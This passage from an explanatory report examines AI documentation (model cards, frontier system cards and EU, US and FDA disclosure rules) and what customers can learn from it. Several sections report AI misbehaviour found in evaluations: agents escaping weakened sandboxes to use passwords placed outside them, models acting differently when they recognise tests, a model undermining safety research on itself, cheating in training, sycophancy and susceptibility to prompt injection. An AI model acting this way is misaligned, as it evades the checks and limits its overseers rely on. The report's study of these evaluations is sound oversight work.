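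Bhat and colleagues studied people who write model cards. They built a tool called DocML that displays a card's sections next to the programmer's code, explains what belongs in each and reminds the programmer of any that are empty. They then randomly assigned eight people to use the tool and eight to work without it. Everyone received a model's code and an incomplete card that contradicted it in three places. They had about 20 minutes to choose between two models and improve the card, and another 20 to develop a new model and update the card to match.

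Three people with DocML wrote about ethical matters, such as the model's use of race, and nobody without it did. This could easily be luck. If the tool made no difference and three of the 16 people were going to write about ethics anyway, there would be a one in ten chance that all three were in the DocML group. The tool didn't make the cards more accurate. The group with it corrected 9 of 24 contradictions (three for each person), and the group without it corrected 10. Both groups had little time, and the people with DocML were still learning to use it, so it might help more in ordinary work.

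Readers seem to prefer short documents. *Impact Assessment Card* (2025) compared a brief card about an AI system's risks and benefits with a longer report. Developers rated the card's usability 67 out of 100 and the report's 59. People who used the card also did better work when deciding whether to recommend the system, but some of them found the card too simple for complex decisions.

A single figure can have a large effect if people see it when choosing a model. In an experiment described in *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?* (2026), people who saw how much energy language models consume were much more likely to choose a small one. Fontys, a Dutch university of applied sciences, has shown people its own cards as they select a model. *Institutional AI Sovereignty Through Gateway Architecture* (2025), its report on the project, acknowledges that Fontys had not yet tested whether this improves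 their decisions.

None of these experiments measured whether a card leads doctors to use a model where it works and avoid it elsewhere, which is what a hospital would most want to know. NHTSA's findings on Tesla's warnings to drivers are a reason to doubt that cards have this effect.

### Why are so many cards thin?

Lack of time is the usual explanation for incomplete documentation, and *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (Appel, 2025), which reviews the research, names effort as an important reason why developers don't follow the standards. But writing down facts that are already available is fairly quick. The employee who wrote the 42 model cards for Hugging Face needed only about 40 minutes for each. Recovering facts that nobody recorded, or running tests that nobody has done, takes much longer.

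Hind, Houde and colleagues interviewed six data scientists at IBM and asked nine developers there to write FactSheets for their own models, using a sample with 39 questions (*Experiences with Improving the Transparency of AI Models and Services*, 2019). Six of the nine later tried again with only ten questions and still found the task difficult and slow. For one FactSheet, finding out how a data scientist had altered the training data took several hours over two days, even though the original table had only 1,000 rows and the data scientist was still available to ask.

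The developers also had trouble saying when people should not use their models, one of the most important things for a manual to include. Most assumed that bias would not be a problem and answered that the question about it did not apply, even when further discussion showed that bias was possible. They often didn't know who would read the document or what that person would need. Hind and colleagues found a clear exception in finance, where separate teams document a model in about 100 pages for regulators whose criteria they know in advance.

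Makers also have commercial reasons to leave information out. Some of IBM's developers worried about recording facts that would make their data or tests look bad, and others were unsure how much they could disclose without helping competitors. Gebru and colleagues warn that a datasheet may expose a company to legal risk. Mamirov and colleagues note that engineers, safety staff and publicists each hold part of the information, that there are several competing formats, and that outsiders have few ways to check whether a document is complete. A company that writes a careful card therefore does more work and may look worse than a rival that leaves the same fields blank.

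Most of these reasons support Kroll's weak thesis. Developers can record changes to their data as they make them, and a company can decide to disclose an embarrassing test. Conditions to avoid are harder to document. A developer may leave that field blank because she doesn't know where the model stops working, and then better records won't help her.

Longer documents would not necessarily be better either. *Suggested Documentation Sections for Models*, guidance from Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies and other organisations, warns against disclosures that become like terms of service, which are so cumbersome that they protect the company instead of informing its customers.

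### Could software write the card?

Automation has already worked for one neglected section of the model card. In 2022, 639 cards had a section on environmental impact, and 542 of them had apparently got it from a tool that trains models and writes part of the card at the same time. Software can also record the training settings, the version and the accuracy on a given test set. Recording them automatically would also prevent the kind of forgetting that Hind and colleagues saw.

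Other fields depend on knowledge that isn't in the code. Hind and colleagues point out that software can't determine what a model is for or list the situations it doesn't suit. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) scored 97,940 AI bills of materials, which are machine-readable parts lists for AI systems, generated from Hugging Face models. It found most of them moderately complete, but model-card information was among the weakest parts. A program that compiles information from a model card can't supply what the card leaves out.

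Language models can search more widely, for instance in academic papers about the model being documented. Recent work on this includes *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* and *MetaGAI* (2026), a benchmark for the task. *RiskRAG* (2025) describes a tool that generates reports on a model's risks. People in a preliminary study preferred these reports to the risk sections of existing cards, but that doesn't show that the reports were right about the particular model. Kroll's warning about software that explains its own outputs applies here too.

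Gebru and colleagues oppose automating datasheets for a different reason. They want the people who create a dataset to read the questions before they begin, when they can still change their plans. Software that fills in the answers afterwards removes this benefit. Partnership on AI's *Literature Review* similarly treats documentation as a process as well as a product, and notes that some information may be lost for good if nobody records it during development. DocML is a compromise, since it prompts programmers while they work but leaves the writing to them.

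Appel also prefers tools of this kind, because full automation often introduces errors, but argues that poor documentation is still better than none. That is reasonable for a model's licence or input image size, but doubtful for its operating conditions. A hospital that finds the operating conditions field blank knows it has to run its own tests, but it may decide not to if the field gives a plausible, invented limit.

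### What would a complete card still lack?

Suppose the company that sells the lung-scan network fills in every field of the model card honestly. Mitchell and colleagues ask for results by type of equipment, so the card has a separate error rate for portable scanners, and the emergency hospital in the earlier example can see that the overall figure doesn't apply to it. This is an improvement, but the template covers only factors that the makers can foresee, so a card could still miss a problem like the one Zech and colleagues found with chest X-rays.

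The hospital would also have to trust the company's results, since model cards have no official test conditions like those for tyres. Mitchell and colleagues doubted that anyone would soon standardise the cards enough to prevent misleading results, and also recommended audits by outsiders.

The fields leave out some subjects. Appel notes that the existing formats don't cover security and proposes adding a section on it. A bank, for example, would want to know whether the makers had tested the model against inputs deliberately altered to fool it.

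A card for a single model also can't describe everything a customer builds around that model. The lung-scan network might work well, but the hospital's software could shrink the images before sending them to it, or display its answers next to the wrong patient's name. Arnold and colleagues chose to document whole services partly for this reason, but even a FactSheet covers only what the supplier provides.

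People who download a model from a site such as Hugging Face can also train it further on their own data. The new model's card can repeat the original card's description of the training data, but not its test results, which were measured before the further training.

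## What do the system cards of frontier models provide and leave out?

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models, often called frontier models, publish system cards, which are much longer than model cards. A system card describes a released AI system and its tests, risks and safeguards. It can cover the software around a model as well as the model itself.

System cards have grown quickly, though unevenly. *Safety First! Modelling Requirements from GPT-5 System Card using Lightweight Safety Models*, by Khuu, Lacroix and colleagues, lists OpenAI's at one page each for GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-3 in 2020, then 60 pages for GPT-4 in 2023. Anthropic documented Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 with an addendum of a few pages. Its card for Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026, has more than 200 pages, and its June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 has 319. Some updates get much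 shorter cards. OpenAI's 2024 card for o1 had 52 pages, while its card for GPT-5.1, an update to an already documented model, had five.

Khuu and colleagues describe system cards as a way to inform auditors and downstream developers, who build products on someone else's model. Researchers, journalists and bloggers also read them, mostly to see what has changed since the previous card. A doctor or an office manager is unlikely to read a 319-page card, which would take more than ten hours at two minutes a page. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI also published a short safety overview that refers readers to the full card.

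### A card from November 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026, with one system card covering both. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), they are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz goes through the card part by part.

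| Part | Main subjects |
|---|---|
| Training | How Anthropic made the model, in general terms |
| Catastrophic risks | Help with biological weapons, automation of AI research, harm from a model that acts against its makers' intentions |
| Cybersecurity | The model's ability to find and exploit flaws in software |
| Safeguards and harmlessness | Responses to harmful requests |
| Agentic safety | Influence campaigns, and prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a text that the model reads |
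| Alignment | Cheating during training, impossible tasks, honesty, escapes from restricted environments, tests by the UK's AI Security Institute |
| Model welfare | Automated interviews with the model |

Some findings in these cards would suit an ordinary manual, but they appear where a customer may not look. To study biological threats, Anthropic had teams of scientists use Mythos 5.2 on research tasks. In one task, about viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without it would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Both figures are people's estimates, and a comparison group working without the model would provide stronger evidence. Anthropic also found that the model overestimated how new its ideas were and cited papers with only shallow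 relevance. Any scientist who uses it to review literature should know this, but few would look for it under biological weapons.

Corrections to system cards can also matter to customers. The change log in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shows that, two days after the release, the company corrected the effort setting at which Fable 5 did best on Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business, from "max" to "high". A customer who relied on the original line would probably have paid more for a worse result.

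Mowshowitz mainly complains that Anthropic collects a great deal of data and then decides by feel whether the model has crossed a risk threshold. He agrees with most of the decisions, including the one on biology, but wants to know what score would have changed it. He disagrees with the decision on AI research. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had just estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, had used a sustained doubling of the pace as its yardstick. The estimate's range is too wide to show whether Anthropic has met it. By contrast, NHTSA set the pass mark for the tyre endurance test in advance.

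METR also wrote a section of the card, without payment. It judged Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results can be checked. METR relied on access to the model over the internet and some information from Anthropic. It made its observations in September, on a snapshot that it elsewhere calls "Model 3 Early". Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR approved it. The model received more scrutiny than most model cards get, but METR was less independent than a test laboratory that buys a tyre in a shop.

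Anthropic relies on a separate document, its August *Risk Report* (2026), for its overall judgement of risk. The report resembles an assurance case. It divides the claim that catastrophic harm is unlikely into eight numbered claims, such as that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and supports several of them with narrower ones. It also lists weaknesses in the argument, including the possibility that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. But the argument is about catastrophes, so it would not help a hospital whose assistant copies the wrong dose into a letter.

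### What can a customer infer from 3.1%?

An AI agent is a model that uses tools to carry out tasks, for instance by running commands or editing files. Developers often confine agents to a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, tools and networks they can reach. *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 used material from outside its sandbox in 3.1% of more than 1,800 test scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5, which is five months older.

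The improvement is much too large to be luck. If the scenarios were independent, a score of 3.1% on 1,800 of them would have a margin of error of about 0.8 percentage points at 95% confidence. The difference between Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5, which scored 3.3%, is well within that margin and could be luck.

A customer can't multiply 3.1% by the number of tasks she runs, because the testers deliberately weakened the sandboxes. She would need something like this:

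expected incidents = tasks × share of tasks with a similar weakness and temptation × rate in the test

If a firm runs 10,000 tasks a month and 0.5% of them take place in a sandbox with such a weakness, it should expect about 1.6 incidents a month with Mythos 5.2 and 19.5 with Mythos 5. If careless administration raises the share to 5%, the firm should expect about 16 a month with Mythos 5.2, nearly as many as with Mythos 5 at 0.5%. Anthropic can't put that share in a system card because it depends on the firm, and the firm probably doesn't know it either.

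The figure also depends on what the testers count. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026), published two weeks after the card, describes another Anthropic test. Siren gives an agent a routine job in one of 26 kinds of weakened sandbox and places something useful, such as a password, just outside, without ever giving the agent permission to leave. Faisal reports that Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models reached outside in 21% to 32% of scenarios. They used what they found in a way that no reasonable reading of the task allowed in only 0.6% to 1.6% of scenarios, compared with 25.8% for Mythos 5. So a buyer can't conclude from the 3.1% that Mythos 5.2 stays inside its sandbox the other 97% of the time.

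The agent's instructions greatly affected how often it reached outside. Removing deadlines and cost warnings changed the rate by at most six percentage points, but removing text that gave the agent broad authority over its machine, or told it to search thoroughly, cut the rate by 23 to 26 points in five of the six models. When the researchers instead named the type of sandbox and added six plain rules, the models became 68% to 96% less likely to reach outside. One rule told the agent to "stop and say so when the task needs something you were not given". A tool for reporting weaknesses also helped. This kind of practical advice belongs in a manual, and customers can follow it without understanding the network.

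Anthropic can't fully explain why its newer models do better. *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026) reports that the company's researchers think training on tasks with explicit boundaries may have contributed. Without a theory like that of heat in tyres, a customer can't tell in which untested sandboxes the improvement will hold. Anthropic warns that the results are not probabilities for real use and that its precautions do not replace repairing the sandbox. The results are good evidence for choosing Mythos 5.2 over Mythos 5 in a similar setting, but a customer can't use them to predict how many incidents to expect.

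### What the maker measured and what it intended

A system card reports how a model behaved, but a customer has to read a behaviour specification to learn how its maker wants it to behave. OpenAI calls this document the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its own a constitution. OpenAI's GPT-4o update broke rules against sycophancy that were in the Model Spec.

Suppose a nurse asks a chatbot about the lethal dose of a drug, and it refuses to answer. Test results might show how often the model refuses harmless questions, but she needs the specification to learn whether the company considers this refusal a mistake. However, someone who reads only the specification may mistake the company's aims for a description of how the model behaves.

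Anthropic's constitution, which cheema quotes, encourages "Behaving consistently, whether or not you think you’re being tested or observed". In Anthropic's audits, recognising a test often affected how Mythos 5.2 behaved, but the constitution sets no limit on how much behaviour may vary, so nobody can tell whether this result meets that standard.

When a developer doesn't state its requirements, outsiders can try to reconstruct them from the system card. Khuu and colleagues did this with OpenAI's 2025 card for GPT-5. Two people searched the card for claims about what the model could do or which dangers the company had reduced. They then worked out what requirement each claim seemed to answer, and settled difficult cases with a third expert. Agreeing on the claims took about ten hours of meetings. They found 74 claims and inferred 22 requirements, none of which OpenAI had written as a requirement.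 Other readers might have divided the claims and requirements differently.

Twenty-nine of the claims supported a single requirement about biological and chemical risks, while only one supported the requirement that GPT-5 be fair. At least six requirements only compared the model with its predecessors. One, for example, was that it hallucinate less. If the previous model made things up in 20% of answers, a model that did so in 19% would meet that requirement, but a user still wouldn't know whether to rely on it. OpenAI's overview of GPT-6 Astra has the same weakness, since it describes the model as significantly safer than GPT-5.6 Sol in higher-risk scenarios.

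One of the 22 was only a promise of further research into emotional dependence and distress among users, which nobody can test a model against. In the same month that OpenAI published the card, the parents of a 16-year-old boy sued the company, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him to take his own life. He had been talking to an earlier model, but parents and teachers still had good reason to want more than a plan for research.

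### Can outsiders check the results?

Outsiders can't reproduce some of the most impressive results in the cards. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, compares the June 2026 card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Several of the strongest scores depended on Anthropic's internal testing software, on very large computing budgets or on settings that customers can't select. The scores may well be right, but a competitor can't check them by running the same tests. Simula found similar practices at the other companies.

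Simula also examined how Anthropic presented bad results. The UK's AI Security Institute had found Mythos 5 about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research by working against attempts to test its behaviour. The model had also become worse at resisting prompt injection and at handling conversations about self-harm. Anthropic disclosed all of this in the card, but under headings that Simula considered too reassuring. Simula found comparable setbacks in the documentation for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It credited Anthropic with disclosing more than its rivals about how its models compare with others and about contamination, which occurs when a model has seen test questions during training. Simula read the documents but did not test the models, so its analysis is evidence about reporting, not about how dangerous the models are.

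The Foundation Model Transparency Index, published by a team led by Stanford University, covers more companies. Its researchers check each company's disclosures against 100 yes-or-no indicators. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, although IBM scored 95. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used and the effects of their models after release. The team changed the indicators and added companies between the two editions, so the fall does not measure how much a typical company's disclosure changed.

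Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), which reviewed more than 150 documents from 13 organisations, also found disclosure weak on effects after release. The leading companies had made significant progress in publishing how people use their models but only moderate progress in reporting incidents, and the others had made limited progress in reporting them. The public still doesn't know how common harms and serious incidents are. For many models this is partly opacity by secrecy, because a company that runs a model on its own computers can study how people use it. But a developer may never learn that a patient followed bad advice after closing the chat.

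### The model and the product

A developer can test a model thoroughly and still know little about a product that another firm builds with it. The firm writes its own system prompt, connects tools such as email or a patient database, and may add a memory that carries information from one conversation to the next. Each of these can create a new kind of failure. A model connected to email, for instance, may obey a malicious instruction hidden in a message.

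Small errors also add up when an agent works through a long task. If a model gets 99% of single steps right, its errors are independent, and it never corrects them, it will complete 50 steps without a mistake only 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰). The actual rate of success may be higher if the agent repairs its errors, or lower if one error makes others more likely, so someone has to test the agent itself on long tasks to measure it.

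Few developers publish such tests. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* describes the AI Agent Index, whose researchers looked for 45 pieces of information on each of 30 leading agents. They used public sources up to the end of 2025 and wrote to the developers. They found nothing public for 198 of the 1,350 entries, or 15%. The gaps were concentrated in the entries that matter most to someone deciding whether to rely on an agent. Among agents that browse the web for a user, 64% of the safety entries were blank.

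Only four of the 30 agents had system cards of their own: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. The developers of 25 agents disclosed no internal safety results, and 23 agents had no published results from outside testers. Leon Staufer, who led the work, says that many developers document the underlying model and treat that as covering the agent too. Since nearly all the agents outside China use GPT, Claude or Gemini, a fault in one of these models could affect many products whose makers have never described how they would respond.

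Even a developer's own product can differ from the model in its card. Anthropic ran its agent tests of Opus 5.5 without the extra safeguards that customers get. This is useful for finding dangerous behaviour, but the results don't describe the product customers use. Fable 5.2 sometimes passes work to another model. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) explains that when Fable blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers those about cybersecurity and Opus 5 answers those about biology. Fable blocks most biology research tasks, so a laboratory that chooses it may need the Opus 5 card as much as the Fable card.

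Early testing showed about 40% fewer biology blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1. Suppose a laboratory sends 1,000 requests a month, and Fable answers 90% of them well while Opus 5 answers 80% well. These figures are invented, unlike the 40%.

| | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Requests that Fable answers | 500 | 700 |
| Requests that Opus 5 answers | 500 | 300 |
| Good answers | 450 + 400 = 850 | 630 + 240 = 870 |

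The laboratory gets 20 more good answers, although in this example neither model has improved.

### When a hosted model changes

Most customers use frontier models over the internet, so the developer can alter the product without sending them anything. Fable 5 changed within days of its release. It originally had a safeguard to limit help with developing frontier language models. By 11 June 2026, two days after publishing the system card, Anthropic had revised the card to describe a replacement, which passes such requests to an Opus model. The original safeguard appears to be the measure that Simula criticised for making the model perform worse on advanced tasks without explicitly telling users. Anyone who tested Fable 5 on those tasks on the first day would have had outdated results by the end of the week.

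A change to a model can break a customer's software without making the model less capable. In 2023 Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-4. They found that the share of its answers to programming problems that could be run directly fell from 52% to 10%, mainly because the June version put formatting marks around its code. A programmer would have ignored the marks, but a system that ran the code automatically would have stopped working.

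Developers often let business customers stay on a version identified by its release date, which gives them time to test the next one. The model then stays the same until the developer retires it, but the filters around it may still change. Access can also end suddenly. Simula reports that an emergency American export-control order led Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every user worldwide. A hospital that relied on either model would have needed a substitute the same day, and any earlier tests of its letters would not have covered that substitute.

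### Why developers withhold details

OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, hardware, training data and training method, citing competition and safety. *Behold Mythos! Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5*, an article on the June 2026 release, lists nearly the same omissions for both models: parameter count, architecture, training data and methods.

Both reasons have some merit. Rivals could copy a successful training method, and a full account of how scientists used a model to work on dangerous viruses might help someone repeat the work. Developers also have a reason to keep test questions secret, because if the next model is trained on them, it may score well without being any better.

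These reasons don't justify every gap. A company could publish how often its model misstates a dose when summarising medical records without revealing its architecture or helping anyone make a weapon. It could also let an outside laboratory test the model on secret questions and publish the scores. Partnership on AI observes that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly direct information to private channels. Those channels may be appropriate for details about weapons, but customers can't see the reports sent through them.

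### The six questions, for a hospital letter

Suppose a hospital wants to use a frontier model to draft letters telling family doctors what happened to their patients. Its staff have read the system card and ask the six questions for a manual.

| Question | What system cards typically provide | What the hospital still has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| What is it for? | Broad fields, such as coding and science, and some forbidden uses | Whether drafting these letters is a suitable use |
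| In what conditions does it work? | The settings of particular tests | Whether its own records and abbreviations are similar enough |
| How well does it work? | Benchmark scores and comparisons with earlier models | How often a letter contains a wrong dose |
| How does it fail? | Many kinds of failure, often with rates from deliberately difficult tests | How often they happen in ordinary letters |
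| What should the user do when it fails? | Mostly an account of the developer's own safeguards | Who checks the letters, and when to stop using the system |
| What changes later? | A card for each major version, sometimes with a log of corrections | What changed in the product between cards |

System cards are most informative about failures. Few manufacturers publish so much about how their products go wrong, and a hospital could learn from a card that it should not let the model act on instructions in a patient's email. The largest gap is information about operating conditions. A chatbot accepts any text, so its developer has no obvious equivalent of a maximum load to state. In a change to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publication, OpenAI warned that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

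The hospital can narrow that gap for its own letters. If doctors check 300 randomly chosen drafts, each for a different patient, and find no wrong dose, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 1% on the rate of wrong doses in similar drafts. They should use the same system prompt, tools and safeguards as in daily use, and keep the 300 records. When the developer announces a new version, or the drafts begin to look different, they can rerun the records and compare the results.

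## What must makers write down by law?

The hospital in that example depends on what the developer chose to publish. Several laws now require makers to write down particular facts for different readers. An authority checking a medical device needs the test reports, while the doctor using it needs to know which patients it suits. The table shows the main rules as of early December 2026.

| Rule | Main readers | Status |
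|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: technical file | Authorities | Postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act: instructions for use | Organisations that use the system | Postponed to the same dates |
| EU AI Act: documents on general-purpose models | The EU's AI Office, firms that build on the model, the public | Applies now |
| California's SB 53 | The public, state officials | Applies now |
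| New York's RAISE Act | The public, state officials | Due to apply from 1 January 2027 |
| American rules on medical device labelling | Doctors and patients | Apply now |
| New EU Product Liability Directive | Courts | Due to apply from 9 December 2026 |

### The technical file and the instructions for use

The AI Act of 2024 requires the maker of a "high-risk" system to write two documents. High-risk systems include stand-alone programs for hiring, education or credit decisions. They also include AI in products that EU safety law already covers, and the National Law Review gives medical devices as an example.

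The technical file is for national authorities and the inspection bodies that certify products. The maker must finish it before the system goes on sale and keep it up to date, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 11 Technical Documentation*. The minimum contents, listed in the European Commission's *Annex IV*, are close to the record Kroll wanted. They include the main design choices and the reasons for them, datasheets on the training data, dated and signed test reports, and a description of later changes.

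The file must also cover "the relevance of the different parameters". The maker of a credit score with ten weights could explain each one, but nobody can do this for a network with a billion. Its makers will presumably describe a few general settings instead.

A hospital that buys the system receives the instructions for use. The European Commission's *Article 13* lists what these must contain, and the list covers all six questions for a manual.

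| Question | Required contents |
|---|---|
| What is it for? | The intended purpose |
| In what conditions does it work? | Known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect accuracy; where appropriate, specifications for the input data |
| How well does it work? | The accuracy that users can expect and how the maker measured it; where appropriate, results for particular groups |
| How does it fail? | Known or foreseeable circumstances, including misuse, that may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights |
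| What should the user do when it fails? | Measures for human oversight, and help with interpreting the output |
| What changes later? | Changes planned in advance, expected lifetime, maintenance and software updates |

The maker does not have to explain how the network reaches its answers, but if the system can produce information that helps explain an output, the instructions must describe that feature. Otherwise, this list includes most of what a reliabilist would want.

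The main weakness is the phrase "known and foreseeable". Before 2018, the makers of a pneumonia network could plausibly have said they had no reason to expect it to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from. That excuse became much less convincing after Zech and colleagues published their findings. Research on one network can therefore add to what the makers of other networks have to look for.

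### Why the EU postponed both documents

Makers of stand-alone systems were originally due to provide these documents from August 2026, and makers of AI in regulated products from August 2027. A few days before the first deadline, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

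One of the main reasons was a lack of technical standards. The European Commission had asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to finish them by August 2025, but they missed the deadline. The delay matters to users as well as to lawyers, because without a standard each company can choose its own test scans and its own definition of an error. A hospital could then read two correct sets of instructions and still not be able to tell which product is better.

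Some systems will be exempt from the new duties for longer. If a maker lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date, it may keep selling identical units without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. For example, if the lung-scan company sells version 4.2 to its first private hospital in July 2028, it could sell the same version to a hundred more in 2030. It isn't clear whether retraining the network on new scans alone counts as a significant design change. If the purpose is to keep the instructions accurate, it should count, because retrained copies of a network can differ greatly on stress tests.

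Medical devices already need instructions under a separate EU law, so the hospital would still have some protection. Buyers of hiring software may have none. The Omnibus sets a final deadline of August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities. It also lets smaller firms use a simplified form for the technical file.

### Who learns what about a general-purpose model?

The makers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, have had a legal duty to document them since August 2025. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. Makers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market when the duty began (Hill, 2025, *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*).

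*Article 53* (European Commission) divides the information among three groups of readers. *Annex XI* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) lists the information for the authorities, and *Annex XII* (European Commission) lists the information for firms that build products on the model.

| Information | AI Office | Firms that build on the model | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended tasks and acceptable uses | On request | Yes | Not required |
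| Architecture and number of parameters | On request | Yes | Not required |
| Training data | Detailed account, on request | Type, origin and selection methods | Summary |
| Computing power and energy used | On request | Not required | Not required |
| Test results | On request | Not on the minimum list | Not required |

Firms that build on a model are supposed to get a "good understanding" of its capabilities and limitations, but the minimum list of what they must be told includes no test results or error rates. A firm that makes a letter-writing tool for hospitals could learn how many parameters the model has without learning how often it misstates a dose. The maker may also withhold trade secrets. A hospital that buys the finished tool has no right to this information under Article 53, because it isn't building a system itself.

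Makers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. The code includes a *Model Documentation Form* that shows who each item is for. Makers must offer other firms the items meant for them without being asked. The authorities must request their items and state the purpose. Makers of free, open-source models are exempt from both sets of documents unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, roughly the danger of large-scale harm from the most capable models.

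If one firm turns another's AI system into a high-risk one, for instance by using a general chatbot to rank job applicants, the original maker has a further duty under the Omnibus to tell that firm about the system's known limitations and the ways it fails. An engineer would expect the same information from a chip maker's safety manual. But the original maker can avoid this duty by clearly stating that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one, and a single line in the terms of use may be enough.

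### Public reports in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The count includes both the first training run and later training, as Zhang Ying (2026) discusses in *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野*. When such a developer releases a new model, it must publish a report on the model's intended uses, restrictions, languages and types of output. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators took part. They must publish and follow a general plan for managing these risks.

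Developers can put the required information in a system card, so the law mostly makes an existing practice mandatory. It adds penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including for materially false statements about catastrophic risk. A developer may remove trade secrets from the published version, but must describe the kind of information it removed and keep the full text for five years.

Legislators amended New York's RAISE Act to follow California's law closely. Developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours in New York, while California gives them 15 days, or 24 hours if someone's life is in immediate danger. New York also sets a higher maximum penalty of $3 million for repeat violations and creates an office to oversee developers.

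Neither law requires a general manual. California's law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A model that writes the wrong dose in one of every thousand letters could harm many patients over a year without meeting that definition.

### What the label of an AI eye test contains

American rules for medical devices come closer to requiring a manual. In 2018 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed the sale of IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, a program that checks photographs of the retina for eye disease caused by diabetes. It gives a result without needing a specialist to read the photographs.

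Federal rules for this type of device require the label to explain how to take good photographs and what can spoil them. The label must warn doctors not to use the device to look for other diseases. It must report clinical performance with confidence intervals and describe the patients and clinics in the trial.

In that trial, which involved 900 patients at ten primary care sites, the program detected 87.4% of cases of more than mild disease and correctly cleared 89.5% of the other patients. The FDA authorised it for adults with diabetes not previously diagnosed with the eye disease, and for one model of camera. Doctors should not use it on pregnant patients, because the disease can progress very quickly during pregnancy, or on people who have had laser treatment or surgery on the eye. The doctor refers patients who test positive to an eye specialist and has those who test negative return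 in 12 months.

This black box is usable even though nobody can follow the neural networks inside it. The makers could write such precise operating conditions because they gave the program one narrow task and tested it in the kind of clinic that would use it. A company selling a chatbot can't specify and test every use its customers find. The trial still can't show that every adult within the stated limits resembles the people who took part.

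The FDA can also approve changes before a maker carries them out. Congress wrote this procedure into law in December 2022. In a "predetermined change control plan", the maker describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and what their risks and benefits are. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application.

Suppose the maker of an eye test like this one wants to add a second camera. The maker's plan might require the new version to detect at least 85% of 400 known cases photographed with that camera. The maker can then release the new version and update the label if it detects 352 cases (88%), but not if it detects 328 (82%). The plan can't easily extend the test to pregnant patients, since the FDA advises makers to keep planned changes within the device's existing intended use.

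Such a plan reduces update opacity, because the maker has to set the test and the pass mark before it knows the result. Developers of frontier models usually publish their tests of a new version only when they release it.

### When a missing warning is a defect

Many gaps in a manual break no specific rule, but the maker may still have to pay compensation if someone gets hurt. *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI* (Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues, 2022) describes three ways for a victim to claim it. She can prove that somebody was careless. For certain dangerous activities, she only has to show that the danger caused her injury. Or she can show, without proving carelessness, that a product was defective, which in Europe means that it lacked the safety the public is entitled to expect.

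Missing information can itself be a defect. The American Law Institute's 1998 restatement of product liability law, which many courts follow, counts a product as defective if reasonable instructions or warnings could have reduced a foreseeable risk and leaving them out made the product unreasonably dangerous. Suppose the lung-scan company knows that its network misreads 5% of scans from portable machines but doesn't tell hospitals. A patient whose tumour the network missed could argue that a warning would have led her doctors to check the scan themselves. She would still have to persuade the court that they would have read the warning and acted on it, which the company's lawyers could dispute by citing NHTSA's findings about Tesla drivers.

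The new EU directive makes it easier to bring such claims over software. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it covers products put on the market after that date. It expressly treats software, including AI, as a product, except for free software developed outside any business. Courts must consider a product's instructions and presentation, its foreseeable uses and any ability to keep learning after sale. A warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe. Makers can also be liable for failing to provide a software update needed for safety.

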